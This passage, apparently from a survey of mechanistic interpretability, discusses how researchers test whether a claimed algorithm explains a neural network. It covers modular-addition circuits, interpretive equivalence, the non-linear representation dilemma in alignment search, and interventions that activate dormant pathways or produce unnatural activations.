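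Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. For the sum 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Clock adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points instead. The midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle also gives 420°. With w as the angle between neighbouring numbers, the logits for a candidate answer c are

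Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6 but zero for 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, so every answer for 9 and 3 gets the same logit. Trained networks reduce this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

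*The Clock and the Pizza* used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. In a network with attention fixed to be uniform, the right answer's logit depended strongly on the distance between the inputs. On a scale from 0 (distance accounts for all the variation) to 1 (it accounts for none), this network scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. When the researchers isolated single circles in the first network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its logits, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

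*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes what the two kinds of network share. Suppose the modulus is 66 and a unit's response to the input a is cos(2π · 11a/66). This wave repeats every six numbers, so the response depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 6. With a modulus of 67, the wave repeats about every 6.1 numbers, so the unit responds to numbers that are only roughly evenly spaced.

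In the exact Chinese remainder theorem, remainders of 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13 leave only one number below 91, which is 10. The networks do something similar with waves of several frequencies, and the right answer is the number that all the waves support. The number of frequencies they need grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. If a network uses m random frequencies, the right answer's logit leads all others by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

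m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With n = 59, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.3. Four frequencies therefore give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4 when the correct answer's logit is 4. Earlier studies found three to seven frequencies in trained networks.

The follow-up *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the two kinds of network are also alike at the finer level. The researchers downloaded the original Clock and Pizza models and examined all first-layer units with the same frequency together. The activations should form a ring under Clock, with one point for each sum, and a filled disc under Pizza, because midpoints can lie anywhere inside the circle. In both models they formed a disc, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The researchers also prove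 that if each unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b, and the network treats its two inputs alike, only a disc or a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) can arise. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

In this case, the conflict at the finer level ended because better measurements counted against one of the explanations, not because researchers moved to a coarser description. Clock had previously passed ablation experiments. The result concerns the first layer after attention, and the two networks could still differ in how strongly their outputs depend on the distance between the inputs.

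Coarsening also has limited power to settle disputes. Every network that adds correctly runs the one-step program "return the sum", so any two explanations of such networks agree at some level. A shared description is informative only if it still predicts what happens when researchers change something inside the network. The account based on remainders does better than the trivial program by this test, because replacing the units with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% in a large share of the networks tested.

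### Comparing algorithms without naming them

If many explanations fit one network, researchers can still ask whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this interpretive equivalence. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test for it, called congruity, needs no description of either algorithm:

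1. Make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit for the task. These changes should leave its algorithm intact.
2. Check whether the activations of two variants of network 1 resemble each other more than they resemble those of network 2. The measure of resemblance is how well a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other.
3. Do the same starting from network 2, and repeat with new variants.

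If both networks run the same algorithm, a variant of the other network should be the closer match about half the time. Let q1 and q2 be the shares of comparisons in which each network's own variant is closer. The score is

1 − |q1 + q2 − 1|.

It is 1 if both shares are one half, and 0 if a network's own variant is always closer. The formula has a weakness, because it also gives 1 if q1 is 1 and q2 is 0. This could happen if the variants of one network are nearly identical while those of the other differ widely.

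Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs in RASP, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers from each. Transformers from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

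They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one almost 20 times as large. But models in a family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar even if they run different algorithms. Two pairs from different families also had unexpectedly high scores, which the researchers could not fully explain.

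Sun and Toneva used the same method to compare how GPT-2 predicts the next token in ordinary text with how it names a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar.

The theory behind the test gives upper and lower limits on how different two explanations can be, based on how similar the activations are. The upper limit becomes loose for very coarse explanations, because networks with very different activations can implement the same explanation. The user must also specify which components the method may alter. To compare GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva took these components from published circuits. If several circuits fit a network, as in the XOR experiments, the choice among them determines which variants count as running the same algorithm.

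## Can an explanation pass when the network does not run that algorithm?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation, but the theory accepts any invertible function as an alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any invertible map, nearly every algorithm for a task passes the swap test on every network that solves the task.

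### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The theorem covers interventions that take their values from other runs, as interchange interventions do. It rests on five assumptions:

- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce identical activations.
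- For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations leads to that output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the program its own unit, in the right order, with at least one spare unit per layer.
- The network solves the task.

The researchers prove that a transformer with randomly drawn weights satisfies the assumption about lost information with probability 1, if one ignores rounding, even though ReLU turns every negative number into zero. They also found that no two of 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network produced identical activations. The assumption about outputs can fail in language models, where some words may never be able to get the highest score, though this seems to be rare.

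The last assumption limits "any algorithm" to programs that give the same ordinary answers as the network, so a program that multiplies can't pass on a network that adds. The theorem is about programs that reach those answers through steps the network doesn't use.

### How a lookup table passes the test

The network that outputs the larger of two numbers illustrates the proof. It computes z = ½(y1 + y2 + y3). The one-bit program for it, which stores only whether the first number is larger, had an IIA of 6.7%, and a suitable map raises this to 100%.

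Suppose each input is a pair of whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the 100 possible pairs are numbered from 1 to 100, so that (5, 3) is 43 and (3, 5) is 25. For each input, the map replaces the three activations with three copies of the pair's number. A table then translates the first copy into the program's bit, so 43 becomes 1 because 5 is larger than 3, and 25 becomes 0 because 3 is not larger than 5.

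| Run | After the map | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (5, 3) | 43, 43, 43 | 2, 0, 8 | 5 |
| Source (3, 5) | 25, 25, 25 | 0, 2, 8 | 5 |
| Base with the bit from the source | 25, 43, 43 | 0.5, 0, 5.5 | 3 |

After the swap, the program predicts 3, the second number of the base. No input produces the mixture 25, 43, 43, so the map may pair it with any unused activations. The activations 0.5, 0 and 5.5 make the network output 3, and they are unused because whole-number inputs give whole-number activations. There are 9,900 such mixtures, and infinitely many unused activations lead to each output, so the map can make every swap produce the output the program predicts.

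The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. With infinitely many inputs, the codes are real numbers, and there are enough to give every run its own. Each code identifies the run's whole history, so any variable of any program can be computed from it. The comparison between the two numbers therefore happens in the table, and whoever builds the map must know in advance what the program predicts for each mixture.

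### Maps learned from data

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that training would find one. Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of map. The first leaves the units as they are and searches for the best way to group them. The second is linear, as in DAS. The third is a reversible network, a chain of non-linear steps that each have an exact inverse. Adding or widening steps makes it more flexible.

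They first repeated the original DAS test on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, the programs that compute one or both relations again scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With the reversible network, both programs scored almost perfectly in every layer. This erased the pattern that had seemed to show where the network stores the relations. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%. Simpler maps gradually caught up during training.

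One program, which stores only the first object, stayed near 50% with every map, although no layer had lost the object's identity. When the researchers trained the reversible network on 1,000 swaps, it matched over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it matched no more than 55% even of the swaps it had trained on. It probably lacked the capacity for the complicated function that the proof describes. So in practice a flexible map doesn't make every program pass, and a program may fail only because the map was too small.

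A more direct test used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. Program P checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then joins the two results with "or". Program Q checks whether the middle pair matches and whether the first or last pair matches, then joins the two results with "and". The researchers used interchange intervention training to make one network run P and another run Q.

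| Network trained to run | Linear map, P | Linear map, Q | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | about 100% | about 75% | Almost perfect for both |
| Q | about 65% | about 100% | Perfect for both |

The researchers could tell which program each of the two networks had been trained to run when they used linear maps, but not when they used the non-linear map.

The experiments on language models used indirect object identification and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. The program stores whether the giver is the first or second person named and answers with the other name. In randomly initialized models of every size, non-linear maps reached 100% IIA. The researchers could also align the program, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

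The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training. A map with eight reversible layers gave almost perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

Random models don't solve the task, so the theorem does not apply to them, but they can still pass. If a researcher swaps nothing, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its usual wrong answer. But a swap between two different inputs usually creates a mixture that no input produces, and a flexible map can send this mixture to activations that give the predicted answer. An IIA far above the network's ordinary accuracy therefore suggests that the map is supplying the answers. This check is easy, but it only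 works on networks that fail at the task.

### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly if they allow only linear maps, but they can match almost any program to the network if they allow any map. There is no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes.

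Most researchers use only linear maps, and the networks trained to run P and Q support that choice. But using only linear maps assumes that networks store variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and that some recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear way. The circle and the helix are weaker counterexamples than they seem, because a rotation can isolate the few dimensions that contain the circle, and a swap can then replace one day with another. Rotations do fail when two variables share a single coordinate, such as the digits of a whole number held in one unit. Linear maps can also mislead, since they can score higher than the network's own accuracy, and DAS found matches in untrained networks with very wide layers.

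A researcher can instead fix the map before making any swaps. Asiaee does this by matching each retained unit to itself, which leaves nothing to fit. But a fixed map reveals only what its designer expected, so one that matches whole units misses variables spread over several units.

Scoring a map's complexity along with its IIA would penalize the lookup table, which needs 100 codes and 9,900 mixtures to support one bit. The same issue arose earlier with probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activations, because a powerful probe can compute the variable itself. Researchers suggested limits on memorization, curves that plot accuracy against complexity, and scores based on description length, but never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. Comparisons between networks are easier to defend. If a one-layer map is enough after training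 but not before, training has made the variable easier to reach. However, training may also make a wrong program's variables easier to reach.

The most promising requirement is that the map work on unseen inputs, because a lookup table has no entry for them. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the largest Pythia model by training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. The map failed for the random model, but for the trained model the non-linear map stayed perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

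A test on new inputs is more informative when they differ substantially from the map's training data. The random models had reached 100% on sentences outside that data, but those sentences reused the same names. The objects in the hierarchical equality test were new lists of random numbers, and a map still scored over 80% on random networks. A likely reason is that a random layer preserves its input, so the map can learn a general rule for checking whether two objects match. In the networks trained to run P or Q, the wrong program also passed on new inputs. Testing on new inputs can therefore expose memorization, but a map that has learned to do the computation itself can still pass.

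### Inputs that always agree

A wrong explanation can also pass with a simple map that is not learned. Suppose a network has inputs X1 and X2, in which X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3. X1 alone determines the output. Suppose also that the two inputs are always equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur.

The proposed program is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The alignment pairs Y1 with X2, Y2 with X3, and Y3 with X5. X2 is the wrong input for Y1.

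| Inputs | Intervention | Network's X2, X3, X5 | Program's Y1, Y2, Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0 | set X3 to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | set X3 to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The program matches the network in the first four rows, which are all the cases the test includes. It fails only in the last row, on an input that never occurs.

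Restricting the program to cases where X1 equals X2 makes its predictions reliable, but the program is still wrong about the cause, because changing X2 alone would not change the output. In this network, inspecting the connections would reveal the error, since nothing leads from X2 to X3. Inspection rarely works in trained networks, so researchers usually need inputs on which the two properties differ, and they first have to notice that the properties always agree in their data.

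More generally, for any finite set of test inputs, one can construct a second network that behaves like the original on all of them but differently on some other input. Only a further assumption can rule out such networks.

### Swaps that wake a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that swapping activations along a direction found by a learned rotation can produce the right answer through a part of the network that is normally inactive. The paper's smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units are h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 2·h2 + h3.

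The unit h1 is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. h2 is dormant, because it could change the output but is always zero. Only h3 carries the number. In the table, x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source.

| Swap | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h1 and h2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

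Swapping h1 or h2 alone has no effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between them works as well as swapping h3. The base and the source differ along this direction because of h1. The swap spreads that difference equally over h1 and h2. As a result, h2 takes the value 2, which it never has on any input, and adds 4 to the output.

Feed-forward blocks in transformers have many disconnected dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space don't affect the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names in indirect object identification. They searched one feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and also the residual stream after the same layer. "Lead lost" is the average percentage of the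 correct name's logit lead that disappears after the swap. Above 100%, the other name takes the lead.

| What the swap replaces | Lead lost | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
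| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

When the researchers removed the disconnected part, most of the effect in the feed-forward block disappeared, as would be expected if the swap worked by activating a dormant direction. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and further experiments supported it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part is a bad test. They apply it to h3, the obviously correct unit in the small network. Lowering h2 by 1 while raising h3 by 2 does not change the output, so the direction of h3 is partly disconnected. Removing that part reduces the swap's output from 5 to 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect.

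That figure depends on how the direction is scaled. Wu and colleagues leave the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the usual swap formula requires, returns the output to 5. They write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. Their conclusion about the small network still holds, but for a different reason. The suspicious direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it, so neither version of the test favours h3. A network with a single output has only one direction that matters, and every other direction looks the same once its disconnected part is removed. The test can be more informative in a real block with 768 outputs.

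Their other objection is that a search has failed if the direction it finds flips only 4.2% of answers, since GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time and successful searches in Alpaca scored around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so three components that each removed half of the lead would together flip the answer. Both points are fair. A researcher who reported only IIA would have dismissed the feed-forward direction, while one who reported the change in logits could have taken it for a discovery.

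Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". Activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, and they see no reason for a faithful representation to avoid those directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that their small network is artificial, because rotating its hidden layer makes the suspicious direction the one that carries the number. But they consider it implausible that every feed-forward block between two communicating components would contain a real copy of the variable that normally cancels itself out.

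### A part that does more than the whole

The most suspicious GPT-2 result is that swapping one direction in the feed-forward block removed 46.7% of the lead, while swapping the whole block removed none. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general check in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that if researchers split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction. In the feed-forward block, the remaining dimensions would have to contribute about −55%.

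Tanyel and Ayvaz find that replacing a learned direction often has a larger effect than replacing the whole state, largely because of how DAS trains the direction. The usual objective keeps rewarding any increase in the probability of the source's answer, so it favours directions with an exaggerated effect. In a small Qwen model that judged a movie review, replacing a direction learned just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state. When they changed only the objective, so that DAS trained directions to match the effect of replacing the full state, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

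Swapping the whole state requires no training, so it is an easy reference to report, but comparing against it doesn't catch every dormant pathway. In the three-unit network, swapping the suspicious direction has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state, so that direction would pass.

### States that the network never reaches

Interventions often create activations that no input produces, and dormant pathways are one result. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a network's states fill a disc. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a state outside the disc, about 1.4 times as far from the centre as the edge. Every possible swap of coordinates stays within the network's natural states only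 if those states fill a box aligned with the axes. Copying values from real runs therefore doesn't guarantee a natural state, because values that each occur on some input may never occur together. The paper also measures such departures in practice for DAS, sparse autoencoders, and adding the average difference between two classes.

Unnatural states can be harmless, for example if later layers ignore the difference. In fact a swap that separates two correlated variables has to create a new combination. Grant and colleagues therefore judge the harm by the claim that the experiment is supposed to support. Their example of a harmful case is a layer that receives four numbers and has three units:

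- u1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- u3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if any unit is positive. The mean of the two natural A states minus the mean of the two natural B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The intervention adds this difference to each B state.

| State | a, b, c, d | u1, u2, u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
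| Natural A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| Natural B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Natural B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B state after the change | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B state after the change | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both changed states get the answer A, so the intervention looks successful. But the first state gets that answer entirely from u3, which is zero on every natural state. The side effects may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, a context signal normally has to exceed 1.25 to produce a third answer, C, but after the intervention on the first B state, 0.75 is enough.

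As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. In the Alpaca experiment on prices, a light penalty brought the states closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. They caution that keeping swapped states closer to natural ones reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

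In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) suggest that distance from natural states is a poor guide to this risk. They planted pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change, and switching them off showed which swaps depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway, because those swaps tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were.

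DAS readily found the planted pathways. When the pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on them. On subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut the pronoun-task share from nearly 100% to under 5%, but DAS still succeeded on almost 90% of examples.

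These results show what DAS does when a convenient hidden pathway exists, but not how often one exists. To estimate that, Liu and Chen ran ordinary swaps on unmodified models, then limited later units to their natural ranges and measured how much of the decision disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful swaps depended heavily on activity outside those ranges. The exceptions came from Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on verb agreement depended on such activity when the researchers barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The low rate for ordinary swaps is reassuring only about pathways this method can detect. When the researchers planted pathways that kept every unit within its normal range and made only the combination unusual, the method detected at most 2.6% of the false successes.
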